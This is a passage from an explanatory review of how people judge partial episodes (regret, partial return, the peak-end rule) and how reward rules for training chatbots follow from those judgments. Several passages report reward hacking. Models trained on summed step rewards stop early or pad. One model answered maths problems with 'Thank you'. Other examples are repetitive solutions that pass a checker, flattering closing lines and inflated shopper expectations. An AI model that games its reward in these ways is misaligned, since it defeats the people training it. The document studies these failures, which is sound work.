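Suppose people judge by regret, but the learner models them as adding up rewards. They prefer A to B, although both lose 2 points. The learner can fit this preference only by giving moves towards the destination a higher reward than moves away from it. The van will still arrive, but the learned reward is now tied to the destination's position on this map and may send the van the wrong way if the destination moves.

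The opposite mistake is also possible. People who judge only what happens in a fragment may prefer a van that picks up a coin to one that heads for the destination. A learner that assumes people judge by regret would infer that picking up the coin was better in the long run, and so might value coins too highly.

Knox and colleagues compared the two mistakes by generating artificial choices from each model on 100 random grids and giving them to both learners. Each learner did best with choices that matched its assumption. When the assumption was wrong, the partial return learner did better than the regret learner. Regret is therefore the riskier assumption if people's choices don't follow it, although in the delivery game their choices were closer to regret than to partial return.

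With all 1,812 human choices, both learners drove almost optimally. With smaller samples, the regret learner did so more often. When the team used only the first batch of 1,437 choices, the regret learner scored 0.999 and the partial return learner scored −12.7, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1.

This failure occurs because adding 2 to the reward for every move raises the partial return of any three-move fragment by 6, which changes no preference between two such fragments. The preferences therefore don't show whether a move loses or earns 1 point, and a reward for moving gives the van an incentive never to arrive. Fragments that end early resolve the ambiguity because they contain fewer moves. When Knox and colleagues removed only those fragments from the full data, the score fell to −12.7 again.

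In the simulations, the partial return learner also did worse without early endings when the artificial choices followed partial return exactly. The problem is the limited information in such choices, and it would remain even if every annotator judged by partial return. The −12.7 therefore does not measure how badly partial return describes people.

Knox and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. Given unlimited choices between all possible fragments, a regret learner always recovers a reward that leads to the right behaviour, whereas a partial return learner may not. In one of their examples, a safe option gives 0, and a gamble either loses 10 or wins some amount, with equal chances. Someone who compares outcomes without error ranks the win first, the safe option second and the loss last, whether the win is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the win is more than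 10. Someone who judges by regret would prefer the gamble when the win is 11 and the safe option when it is 9, whether the gamble wins or loses.

The drawback of regret is that it takes a lot of computation. V depends on the reward, which the learner is still estimating, so every adjustment to the reward changes the value of every state. Knox and colleagues approximated V on their small grids using a set of driving strategies they had worked out in advance. They expect a suitable set to be harder to find in complex tasks.

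### Influencing which model people follow

A developer could also keep the formula and change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the same delivery game. They randomly assigned people to a control group or a group that they nudged towards one of the models.

In one experiment, people saw each fragment's partial return or its regret on the screen but were not told to use it. In another, people learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised choosing by it. A third experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", and the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

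| What changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on the screen | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Training, same game | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Clear | None |
| Wording of the question | 9 | Small | Too small to rule out chance |

The groups were small, and the statistical tests count each choice separately, although each person made up to 50. The evidence is therefore weaker than the p-values suggest, especially for the effect of wording. In the training experiments, people who had learned about partial return answered "which path has the highest score so far?", while the control group answered the neutral question, so some of the effect may come from the question rather than the training.

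In the different game, people steered a spaceship, and the rewards were new. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that those who had learned to calculate regret were tired by then. This group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 for those who had learned partial return. There was also less room for training to have an effect, because the control group's choices already fitted regret fairly well.

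People also found regret the more sensible rule. After training in the original game, those who had learned to choose by regret rated their agreement with that rule at 6.3 out of 7, while those who had learned to choose by partial return rated theirs at 4.2.

In the experiment with figures on the screen, everyone's practice games displayed an "opportunity cost", another name for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they taught the game as the 2022 study had, so the earlier participants may have seen the same display, which could have nudged them towards regret. This probably doesn't explain the whole 2022 result, since control groups in the later experiments saw only a running score during practice and still tended towards regret.

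A final experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. One group answered the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers meant this wording to make people take into account the position the van actually reached, including any luck. Instead, it moved their choices significantly towards regret, which ignores luck. The researchers had picked their questions by voting among themselves, and this result suggests that such wording needs testing on annotators first.

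A judgment of a fragment therefore depends partly on the question, and a developer should choose the question and the formula together. When annotators compare two replies in the middle of a conversation, they are likely to judge something like partial return if asked "Which reply is more useful in itself?" and to look ahead if asked "Which reply leaves the user better placed?" A learner that treats the two sets of answers as interchangeable will misinterpret at least one of them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that language model training mostly treats a reply as a single step, which removes the difference between the formulas, and they expect the choice to matter more as models take on longer tasks.

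Closer agreement with a formula did not always improve learning. The partial return learner did worse with choices from people trained to follow partial return than with the control group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the missing information described above. They also suggest collecting both kinds of judgment, because each supplies information the other lacks. For example, judgments based on partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while judgments based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

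### Rewards that depend on history

In both models, the reward for each move depends only on that move and the states just before and after it. Many things people care about depend on more than that. For example, the correction in the tenant's answer is valuable because the answer contained an error. A reward computed from the correction alone would be just as high if the chatbot had apologised for a mistake it never made.

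One remedy is to count everything so far as part of the state. Another is to let the reward depend on history and to give some moments more weight than others:

fragment score = w₁ × r(h₁) + w₂ × r(h₂) + … + wₙ × r(hₙ)

Here hₜ is everything in the fragment up to moment t, r(hₜ) is the reward for that moment in light of what came before, and wₜ is its weight. If every weight is 1 and the reward ignores earlier moves, the score is the partial return. If only the peak and the end have weight, and their weights are equal, the score is the peak-end average. The Preference Transformer, a 2023 model that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite, has this general form.

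Learned weights would be hard to interpret. A large weight on the last moments of a clip could mean that people remember those moments best, as the peak-end rule suggests, or that people care about where the clip is leading, which the last moments show most clearly. Researchers could distinguish these explanations with clips that end on a pleasant moment in a bad position, such as a van picking up a coin just before a dead end. People should rate such a clip higher if they judge it by the moments they remember best than if they judge it by where it is leading.

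The plain sum is popular mainly because it is convenient. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, use it and say that its advantage is mathematical simplicity rather than psychological evidence. They warn that people watching a video may follow the peak-end rule, or may judge what they expect to happen next or what nearly happened, neither of which the sum includes.

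To reduce the peak-end effect, they showed two short videos side by side, looped them and set no time limit, so that viewers could watch every part many times. They did not measure the effect or compare looping videos with videos that played once, so nobody knows whether this worked. Looping, like rereading, should reduce the effect if it comes from forgetting parts of the video, but not if it comes from giving the peak and end more weight. It also doesn't stop viewers from judging what they expect to happen next.

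Bewley and Lecue also ran into a problem with dividing credit equally over time. In one task, a maze with food in the upper part, most of the recorded runs that reached the upper third went on to the food, so people liked those runs. The learned reward covered the whole upper third, so the agent trained on it had no reason to continue to the food. Bewley and Lecue suspect that dividing credit equally obscured the importance of reaching the food.

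### Inferring value from the timing of a correction

People also judge unfinished behaviour when they step in to stop it. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from a study in which 120 people watched a robot arm pick up and place objects and could pause and redirect it at any point. A correction is a judgment made while the task is still in progress. It is probably also a forecast, since people may be reacting to where the arm is heading as well as to what it has done.

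Nobody rated the arm while watching it, so Wang had to assume how a person's opinion changed before they corrected it. One assumption is that the value of the robot's behaviour falls at every moment until the person intervenes, and the other, which Wang bases on the peak-end rule, is that it rises to a peak and then falls. The time of the peak is unknown, so the method alternates between guessing it and refitting the value function, the formula that scores the arm's movement at each moment.

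Wang also trained a value function on the correction itself, assuming that each moment of the corrected movement was better than the matching moment of the robot's original plan. The tests were to infer where the person wanted the object to go and predict how soon they would intervene.

| Assumption used in training | Error in inferring the goal | Error in predicting the correction |
|---|---|---|
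| Value falls until the correction | 0.159 | 0.94 seconds |
| Value peaks, then drops | 0.239 | 1.11 seconds |
| The correction is better than the plan | 0.073 | 1.18 seconds |

Steadily falling value did better than peak-and-drop on both tests. How people corrected the arm was more informative about their goal, while the movement before they stepped in was more useful for predicting when they would step in. Wang's combination of falling value with the comparison between correction and plan was among the best on both tests.

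These results don't show that people's opinion of the arm fell steadily. A value function trained to fall until the correction works rather like a countdown, so it should predict the timing of the correction well, whatever people felt. The peak-and-drop version could have done worse only because it is harder to fit, since fitting it also requires locating a hidden peak.

The study also doesn't test the peak-end rule, which concerns judgments made in retrospect, whereas Wang's assumption describes how value changes before people intervene. To test that assumption directly, researchers could have people record their opinion continuously with a sliding knob as they watched the arm, as viewers did in the film study, and compare these recordings with the moment they intervened. A control group without the knob would show whether recording an opinion changes when people intervene.

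## Whether moments or retrospect should have authority

Someone can dislike almost every second of a robot arm's movement and still be pleased with where it puts the object. More ratings would show how far the two judgments differ, but not which one a developer should act on, because that depends on what makes something good. Economists and philosophers have argued about this mostly in relation to pain, happiness and whole lives, and their arguments fit some AI outputs much better than others.

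### The case for moments

In their 1997 paper, Kahneman and colleagues imagine a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast, but he forgets by the next morning, so he has no preference between them. His memory and choices show no difference between the toasters, even though one hurts him. Kahneman and colleagues think ordinary people resemble this patient more than economists assume, because people choose by what they remember, and their memories leave things out.

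Their alternative starts from instant utility, which is how good or bad a moment feels at the time. They compare it to felt temperature, which is just as private, yet researchers measure it routinely. Both scales have a natural zero. If someone keeps one hand in each of two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other, eventually neither hand feels hot or cold. In the same way, a moment can feel neither good nor bad.

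Plotting instant utility against time gives the profile of an episode. To rank profiles of different shapes and lengths, Kahneman and colleagues propose three conditions on total utility, their term for how good the episode was overall:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Neutral stretches | Adding a stretch that feels neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged |
| Better moments | Raising the instant utility of any moment never lowers the total |
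| Separate stretches | Replacing one stretch with a better one raises the total, whatever comes before or after it |

They prove that a ranking of episodes meets all three conditions, plus a technical requirement of continuity, exactly when it follows the size of

∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is instant utility at time t, and the integral runs over the whole episode. The function v sets how much each level of feeling counts. It is zero for neutral feelings and never falls as feelings improve.

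The proof divides the period into at least three equal slices. Under the third condition, the worth of a feeling in one slice can't depend on the feelings in the others. An earlier theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman implies that the total must then be a sum with one term per slice. The first condition makes every term follow the same formula, because a pleasure is worth as much before a neutral stretch as after one. Making the slices thinner and thinner turns the sum into an integral.

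The theorem does not determine v. For example, if v is −10 for severe pain and −2 for mild pain, a minute of severe pain is as bad as five minutes of mild pain. If we also assume that raising instant utility by the same amount, for the same length of time, in two episodes never changes which one ranks higher, then the ranking follows ∫ u(t) dt, the unweighted area under the curve of instant utility.

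Either formula depends only on how long each level of feeling lasts, so an episode played backwards would have the same total. Kahneman and colleagues defend this by pointing out that someone who assesses a whole episode is not at any particular point in it. A person deciding at noon may care more about the next hour than about the evening, but an assessor with the entire profile has no such reason to favour one hour over another.

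Computing the integral can also correct casual impressions. An hour with ten minutes of pleasure and fifty of pain was good on balance only if the average intensity of the pleasure, after applying v, was more than five times that of the pain.

### How well the conditions hold up

The first two conditions are enough to rule out the cold-water choice, in which most men preferred the trial with an extra half-minute of discomfort. Replacing that half-minute with a neutral one makes the trial no worse, by the second condition, and removing the neutral half-minute then makes no difference, by the first. This leaves the short trial, so it must be at least as good as the long one. Someone who rejects only the third condition still has to explain how adding pain could make a trial better.

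The first condition rules out giving later pleasures extra weight. Putting a neutral stretch before a pleasure delays it, so accepting the condition means accepting that delay makes no difference.

Alexandrova (2005), in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'*, gives an example that challenges the second condition. ("Objective happiness" is Kahneman's later name for the integral of instant utility.) She imagines feeling elated when a rival fails, then looking back with shame and deciding that she had been pleased but not happy. The elation raised her instant utility, but she doesn't accept that it made that period of her life better. Kahneman could answer that shame is unpleasant and will lower the total when it comes. Alexandrova replies that this misses the point, because she is also revising her judgment of the earlier time.

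The third condition is the most important for the integral, and Kahneman and colleagues concede that it is false of activities. For example, a strenuous walk may make for a better afternoon than a book if the person spent the morning working at a computer, but not if they spent it playing tennis. They therefore apply the condition to feelings instead. If tennis has made the walk exhausting, the walker's ratings during the walk already reflect that, so there is no need to count the morning's influence again.

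This works for influences that a person feels, but it fails if a later event can change the value of an earlier one without changing how either felt.

### The case for retrospect

Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, argues that later events can do this. He compares a life that climbs from deprivation to success and a peaceful retirement with one that slides from a blissful childhood into misery. Even if both lives contain equally good and bad moments in opposite orders, and so the same total of momentary well-being, he expects most people to think the rising life better. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, calls this preference for an upward slope the shape of a life hypothesis and asks what best explains it.

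Velleman doubts the explanation that later years count for more. A politician who could have ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties might not care which if he knew nothing else about his life, but he would care if he learned that the early success came before a collapse and the late one after a long struggle.

Velleman compares two lives that feel equally good or bad at every point in time. In one, ten troubled years of marriage end in divorce, and a happy second marriage follows. In the other, the same ten years lead to happiness with the original partner, and the person comes to see them as its foundation. Velleman prefers the second life because its bad years contributed to the later happiness. If he is right, no formula that uses only the profile can be correct, however it weights early and late moments, because the two lives have identical profiles.

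A later judge may also know more. Alexandrova borrows a case from the philosopher L. W. Sumner in which a woman lives happily with a partner who is secretly using her. When she finds out, she might say that she had been happy but not doing well, or that she had been neither. Alexandrova thinks either answer could be reasonable. A researcher who only adds up the woman's reports from before she found out cannot account for what she learned later.

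Alexandrova's other argument is about who gets to decide how much each hour counts. Researchers often justify asking people about their own happiness by saying that each person is the best judge of it. That is hard to reconcile with a formula that fixes the weight of each hour in advance. Someone who values family above gardening may want an hour with their children to count for more than an equally pleasant hour in the garden, and a mountaineer may call a gruelling expedition as good as life gets.

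Those who favor judging by moments have a good reply to the case of the rising life, which is that people also prefer improvement when no story gives it meaning. Ariely's volunteers, for example, judged rising pressure on a finger to be worse than the same pressure falling. The preference for rising lives may come from the same habit of judging by trends and endings. If it does, it is weak evidence about what makes a life good.

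That reply does not undermine the marriage case, since both lives follow the same trend. Hersch and Weltman (2022) describe a position they call well-being atomism, on which a life's value for the person depends only on the value of its moments. An atomist could prefer one marriage only if some moment in it was worth more than its counterpart in the other. Another work titled *Well-Being and Time* gives narrative a role only where it affects experience.

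Velleman's argument also supports memory less than it may seem to. He claims that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, but this does not mean that people remember wholes accurately. He also insists that a misfortune that led to something good was still just as bad while it lasted. Success in adulthood may compensate for a miserable childhood without making the childhood any less miserable, so he lets neither the moment nor retrospect overrule the other. Nothing compensated for the extra half-minute in the cold-water trial, since the men learned nothing from it and nothing good came of it, but they still remembered the longer trial as less bad.

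An observation by Kahneman and colleagues suggests how to distinguish the mountaineer's verdict from those of the men in the cold-water trial. Varey and Kahneman's participants favoured longer episodes with milder endings when they judged each one separately. But people who chose directly between a long and a short version almost always picked the one with less pain. If someone drops a retrospective verdict after seeing the full record, the verdict was probably a mistake. The mountaineer would keep hers, because she knows that the climb hurt. Alexandrova proposes a similar procedure for some settings, in which an interviewer reviews the record of momentary feelings with the person, who can then revise it in light of their values.

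### Adding pain to improve a memory

The conflict becomes practical when a doctor could prolong a colonoscopy by a few mildly uncomfortable minutes so that the patient remembers it as less painful. Broome (*More pain or less?*, 1996) shares Kahneman's intuition that the doctor should not. He suggests that pain is bad in itself, whoever feels it and whenever it comes, so there should be as little of it as possible, whereas pleasure matters because it is good for the person who has it, so we let that person decide how to value it. If a listener would rather a concert ended right after its best piece, we need not insist that they hear more, even if they would enjoy it. Broome admits the evidence suggests that this asymmetry between pain and pleasure can't be worked out consistently.

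Beardman (2000), in *The choice between current and retrospective evaluations of pain*, rejects Kahneman's explanation of the cold-water choice and offers other interpretations, each of which brings in different values. *Our choice between actual and remembered pain and our flawed preferences* (2000) supports her view that the preference need not be an irrational product of false memory. But Kahneman and colleagues had ruled out one charitable interpretation, that the men chose the long trial for the relief afterwards, because the relief was more intense after the short trial.

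Patients' answers depend on when the doctor asks, so asking them does not settle whether moments or retrospect should have authority. In *Preferring more pain to less* (2013), a philosopher's blog post, a patient still in pain refuses the extra minutes, but later envies a friend whose doctor never asked and who remembers an easier procedure. Perrett (1999), in an article with the same title, argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma for doctors.

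Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, finds real difficulties with this practice. The main benefit in his analysis is that patients who remember less pain may come back for screening, and doctors may then catch diseases earlier, when treatment costs less. Prolonging a procedure by a couple of minutes would cost the clinic almost nothing.

The main obstacle is consent. Doctors don't have to explain every detail of a procedure, but most patients would want to know about added discomfort that has no immediate medical purpose. Telling them might weaken the effect, much as a placebo can stop working once the patient knows what it is, and Armitage calls for research on whether it does. If the doctor says nothing, patients can't refuse the added discomfort because they don't know about it, which Armitage considers unacceptable paternalism.

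Armitage also rejects a defence based on double effect, the doctrine that a person may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good. The doctrine requires that the doctor not intend the harm as a means, and Armitage thinks that prolonging the pain breaks this requirement. This is debatable, because the mildness of the ending, not the pain, improves the memory, and the doctor would be glad if the added minutes did not hurt at all. The defence fails more clearly on another requirement, that there be no way to achieve the good without the harm. Doctors have other ways to encourage patients to return, and better pain relief at the worst moment might improve both the experience and the memory.

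The benefit is also less certain than Armitage assumes, because the colonoscopy trial gave only weak evidence that a milder ending brings patients back.

A chatbot's developer can improve endings even more easily, for instance by having every answer close with a confident summary or a compliment. A summary is justified if it helps the reader use the answer. If a closing line only raises the rating, one test, suggested by Armitage's concern about openness, is whether users would object if they knew why it was there.

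### From experiences to outputs

Kahneman and colleagues limit their theory to cases where "a separate value judgment" has already established that experienced utility matters. Alexandrova argues that this judgment must be made case by case. When doctors want to spare patients needless pain, the integral of momentary experience over time may be the right measure. In a court system, fairness matters more than how pleasant the participants find it. In services for disabled people, dignity and autonomy matter as well as pleasant feelings.

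Most AI outputs are more like the court system. A program is good if it does its job reliably and other people can maintain it, and an essay is good if it is accurate, clear and well argued. Someone can enjoy reading a false essay or be bored by a correct program.

A patient's report of pain during a colonoscopy comes close to being the fact itself, and nothing that happens later can show that the procedure didn't hurt. A reader's score for half an essay is an estimate of something outside the reader, so the second half can show that it was wrong. The evidence available later also differs. The patient looking back has lost most of it, while a reader who finishes the essay with the text on screen has everything the earlier reader had and more. A later judgment that differs from an earlier one is therefore more likely to be a distortion for the colonoscopy and a correction for the essay.

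The final judgment can still be wrong, for instance if the reader was swayed by a polished conclusion. But the reader can reread the output to check that judgment, unlike a patient, who can't feel past pain again.

The three conditions behind the integral also fail for essays and programs. Padding affects their quality. A more exciting opening can make an essay worse if it announces an argument that the essay never makes. Replacing one part of a program with a faster version can break the rest if the new part takes data in a different format. So there is no reason to expect the value of the whole to be a sum of separate scores for its parts.

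A story or a conversation with a companion chatbot is closer to an experience. Someone who talks to a chatbot because they are lonely wants, among other things, to feel less lonely while they talk, and momentary ratings can measure that directly. If Broome is right about pleasure and pain, readers should decide for themselves how to weigh the pleasures of a story, but distress caused by a companion chatbot would count against the chatbot even if the user later forgot it.

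### Four hard cases

Suppose a chatbot writes a proof that begins with a failed approach, abandons it and succeeds by another route. A reader spends ten minutes confused, at −2 per minute, and five minutes satisfied, at +3. The integral of these ratings is −5, but the proof is valid. On validity, the retrospective verdict should fully override the momentary ratings, provided the reader has checked that the final argument uses nothing from the failed one. Whether the false start belongs in the text is a separate question. If it shows why the obvious approach can't work, it resembles a misfortune that someone has learned from. Otherwise it only wasted ten minutes of the reader's time. An editor could test this by deleting the false start and seeing whether readers lose anything.

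A story with a dull middle and a fine ending is a harder case, because boredom matters to someone reading for pleasure. Suppose a reader spends 20 minutes at +2, 60 minutes at −1 and 10 minutes at +5, for a total of 30. Cutting the middle would raise the total to 90 if the ending still rated +5. Even if the ending fell to +1 without the slow chapters, the total would be 50, so an author who goes by the integral should cut them in either case.

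In the second case, a reader could reasonably disagree, because the slow chapters make the ending moving. To check that this reader hasn't forgotten the boredom, researchers could remind them how they rated the middle and describe the shorter version. If they still prefer the full story, their verdict should stand. But that verdict doesn't cover readers who gave up halfway, who are missing from ratings collected at the end.

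Retrospective judgments are less reliable when an answer reverses itself. Chatbots often display text as they generate it, so people can act on the opening before the rest exists. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe together. The chatbot says yes, then three paragraphs later mentions a dangerous interaction and withdraws the advice. By then the person has taken both. A rater who sees only the finished text might score it well for catching the error. The person's own feelings while reading the opening would have been no better a guide, because the opening was reassuring.

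Velleman's distinction matters here because the correction can change what the mistake means but not the effect it has already had. The most useful judgment would come from someone who knows the subject and asks, after each paragraph, what would happen to a reader who acted at that point. Suppose one reader in twenty acts on the opening and loses 100 points of well-being, while everyone else gains 3. The average reader ends up about 2 points worse off. If the chatbot had shown the answer only when it was finished, and everyone had read to the end, the same text would have harmed nobody. The right score therefore depends on both what the answer contains and how the chatbot delivers it.

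In the last case, someone spends a pleasant evening talking to a companion chatbot and regrets it a week later. The evening was still pleasant, despite the regret. How much the regret should count depends on the reason for it. The person may have discovered that the chatbot flattered them into a bad decision. Like the woman with the deceitful partner, they now know something they would have wanted to know at the time, so the later judgment deserves more trust. Or they may wish they had spent the evening with friends, and they get to decide how to value their own time.

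But the regret may only reflect a low mood or a friend's mockery. Alexandrova cites findings that people's reports of their well-being vary with the weather and the order of the questions. A researcher should ask why the user regrets the conversation, let them reread it and ask again on another day. The researcher should do the same when a user found a conversation unpleasant at the time but is later glad of it, for example because the chatbot talked them out of a bad investment.

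## What a model learns from each kind of reward

After deciding which judgments to trust, a developer still has to turn them into a reward. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so small quirks in the scores can become habits in the model, as when video generators learned to favour slow motion. The rule for combining scores can cause similar problems even when every individual score is right.

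### One answer under six rules

Suppose a rater scores a four-paragraph answer by judging the text so far after each paragraph, and the scores are 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9 out of 1. The third paragraph contains a mistake and the fourth corrects it. The chatbot could have stopped after two paragraphs, or it could add a fifth that repeats earlier points and leaves the score at 0.9.

| Reward | First two paragraphs | All four | All four plus filler |
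|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.68 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Peak-end average (best and last) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Last score only | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total change since paragraph one | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Summing the scores rewards padding. Every extra paragraph that leaves the score at 0.9 adds another 0.9 to the total, which gives the chatbot an incentive never to finish. If raters expressed the same opinions on a scale from −1 to 0, every extra paragraph would lower the total, and the chatbot would have an incentive to stop at once.

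The mean rewards stopping while the average is high, even when continuing would improve the answer. If the fourth paragraph had raised the score only to 0.75, the mean for the full answer would be about 0.59. The chatbot would get a higher reward, 0.6, by stopping after two paragraphs, although the full answer would be better, at 0.75 against 0.7. The mean can also reward filler, as it does in the table, because repeating a high score raises the average.

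If the reward is the minimum score, the two-paragraph answer wins. The correction in paragraph four doesn't raise the reward, because the minimum is still 0.4, so the chatbot learns to avoid anything that might lower the score even briefly. That caution suits a proof, which one false step can ruin, but it would be wrong for a chatbot that ought to raise a difficult exception or admit a mistake.

The peak-end average rewards one high point and a strong finish, and does not penalize a careless middle. If the worst moment counts as the peak, which is more likely for written answers, the full answer gets (0.4 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.65, and the chatbot has to avoid bad moments as well as finish well.

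These incentives also depend on what the raters score. If they judged each paragraph separately, they would probably give the filler a low score, and both the mean and the minimum would discourage it. The sum would still reward it if its score was above zero.

### Summed and minimum step rewards

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared two of these rules in training. The researchers trained a process reward model on PRM800K's human step labels and used it to reward language models for their solutions to about 8,000 competition maths problems. One version credited each step with the sum of the rewards from that point on, as reinforcement learning normally does. The other used the lowest of those rewards.

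In one of their training examples, a model wrote three planning steps and then six steps of working that contained errors. The figures they give imply that, under the sum, the planning steps earned 2.71 in total and all nine steps earned 2.54. The model would have scored higher by stopping after the planning steps, and models trained on the sum learned to do this. Training on the same example with the minimum made all nine steps less likely, especially the first wrong one.

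To apply the minimum without rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues changed the rewards before the code added them up:

new reward for step i = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the steps, and T controls how strongly the lowest reward dominates. With T at 0.1, the value used in training, and two steps rewarded 0.9 and 0.4, the second step gets over 99% of the weight. The new rewards then add up to almost exactly the minimum.

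The table shows average scores on five sets of maths problems for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Reward used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 39.5 |
| Step rewards, summed | About 30 |
| Step rewards, minimum | 49.3 |
| Final answers only | 48.3 |
| Minimum step rewards, plus known answers for 10% of problems | 53.3 |

Training on the sum collapsed after 25 updates. The minimum did about as well as rewarding final answers (the five scores behind the 49.3 average 48.3) and reached the same accuracy on one problem set with about 30% as many updates. About nine-tenths of the combined reward's lead comes from a single problem set, so the lead is less secure than it looks. The combination also came first with two other base models, but by only 2 to 3 points.

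The minimum delayed cheating but did not prevent it. After about 270 updates, the model began to answer maths problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model reads from left to right, so a step's score does not depend on whether anything follows it. "Thank you" contains no error, so it scores well. Running judgments generally have this weakness, because an acceptable opening can be a worthless answer if nothing comes after it. Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems was enough to keep training stable.

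Checking final answers also misses some faults. In a run that gave step rewards double weight, the model started producing long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker still accepted, and training collapsed within five updates.

The minimum may also work less well outside mathematics. In Nath and colleagues' tool-use tasks, it poorly predicted which attempts would succeed.

### Rewarding changes in the score

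A developer can avoid rewarding filler by rewarding only the change in score that each new paragraph brings. The middle scores then cancel:

(0.7 − 0.5) + (0.4 − 0.7) + (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4

A filler paragraph that leaves the score at 0.9 earns 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 when the reward is the improvement in score. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* also contrasts rewarding a score's current value with rewarding its improvement.

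If the count starts from the first paragraph, the chatbot can earn more by opening badly, because it writes that paragraph too. It could open with something worth 0.1, finish at 0.9 and earn 0.8. The count should start before the chatbot has written anything, from a value that is the same for every answer to that prompt. If that value is 0, the example earns 0.9, with or without the filler.

The reward must also fall when the score falls. Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated bicycle was rewarded for heading towards a goal but not penalised for heading away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. A chatbot with the same kind of reward could make mistakes on purpose to be rewarded for correcting them. If the example answer earned credit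 only for rises in its score, it would get 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, of which 0.3 is for recovering what it lost in paragraph three.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. They assign every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a written answer, the state is the prompt plus the prefix, and the potential could be a running judgment. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

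F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the learner values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. Their theorem is that adding F to the original reward does not change which ways of behaving are best. The proof shows that F lowers the value of every possible action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the actions keep their order. Without further knowledge of the task, no other kind of extra reward comes with this guarantee.

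The theorem holds only if the potential depends on the state alone. A rater asked "Did this edit help?" might say yes to cutting a sentence and then yes to restoring it. No potential can produce both answers, and a model could keep earning rewards by repeatedly cutting and restoring the sentence. Scoring each version once and rewarding the difference between scores avoids this.

The formula must also use the learner's γ. If γ is 0.9 and the developer rewards the plain change in score, raising the score from 0.4 to 0.9 and then letting it drop back earns 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.05 for no progress. With γ in the formula, the same rise and fall earns exactly as much as staying at 0.4 for two steps.

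If γ is 1, every attempt must eventually reach a final state with no further reward and a potential of zero. An answer with a potential of 0.9 therefore loses 0.9 when it ends, which cancels everything it gained along the way. The extra rewards add up to the same total for every answer, so they can guide learning, but a separate reward is needed to distinguish better finished answers from worse ones. If a developer lets the chatbot keep the 0.9, the last running judgment becomes the real reward. That may be a sensible choice, but the theorem no longer applies, so errors in that judgment can change which answers the chatbot learns to prefer.

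The theorem also doesn't fix a bad original reward. If people who rate finished answers prefer flattery, a model trained with these extra rewards will still learn to flatter, perhaps sooner. The theorem is also about the best possible behaviour, which a limited training run may never reach. Klassen points out that the ideal potential would be the true value of each state, because learning would then be easy. Prefix value is therefore a more natural choice here than step correctness.

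### When the learning algorithm favours peaks

A model can overvalue peaks even if its raters do not. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to estimate the value of two ten-step paths. One gives 2 points at every step. The other gives 10 points at step three, 6 at step ten and nothing at the other steps. If each reward loses 5% of its value for every step of delay, the steady path is worth 16.05 and the uneven one 12.81.

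The learning algorithm used eligibility traces, which pass credit for a reward back to earlier steps. A setting from 0 to 1 controls how far back the credit reaches. When the setting was between about 0.15 and 0.5, the network valued the uneven path more highly. Veselý and colleagues explain that an unexpected reward of 10 produces a very large correction, which changes the network more than many small corrections from rewards of 2. The bias disappeared with RMSprop, a training method that scales down unusually large corrections.

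They suggest that the human peak-end rule may arise in a similar way, but the experiment involved no people, did not separate the effect of the peak from that of the ending, and used a network with only 16 hidden units. Developers usually train large language models with methods that scale corrections much as RMSprop does, so this bias may not affect those models. Still, if a model seems to respond only to highlights, its developer could train a copy on artificial scores with a known correct total before attributing the problem to the raters.

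### Ratings given after simulated consequences

No combining rule helps if people misjudge the finished output. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, satisfaction with one chatbot fell sharply once buyers learned what they had bought. Their explanation is that a rating on the spot depends on what the person expects to happen, and a chatbot can raise expectations without improving the outcome:

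rating on the spot: expected benefit, given what the person now believes

rating in hindsight: expected benefit, given what a separate model of the world predicts

The chatbot can influence the person's beliefs but not the separate model's predictions about the product. Liang and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the consequences before anyone gave a rating. The ratings used in training also came from a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, which played the shopper, decided whether to buy, found out whether the product was suitable, and then chose the better of two conversations. Smaller Llama models learned from 10,000 of these choices. Others learned from choices that the simulated shopper made before finding out.

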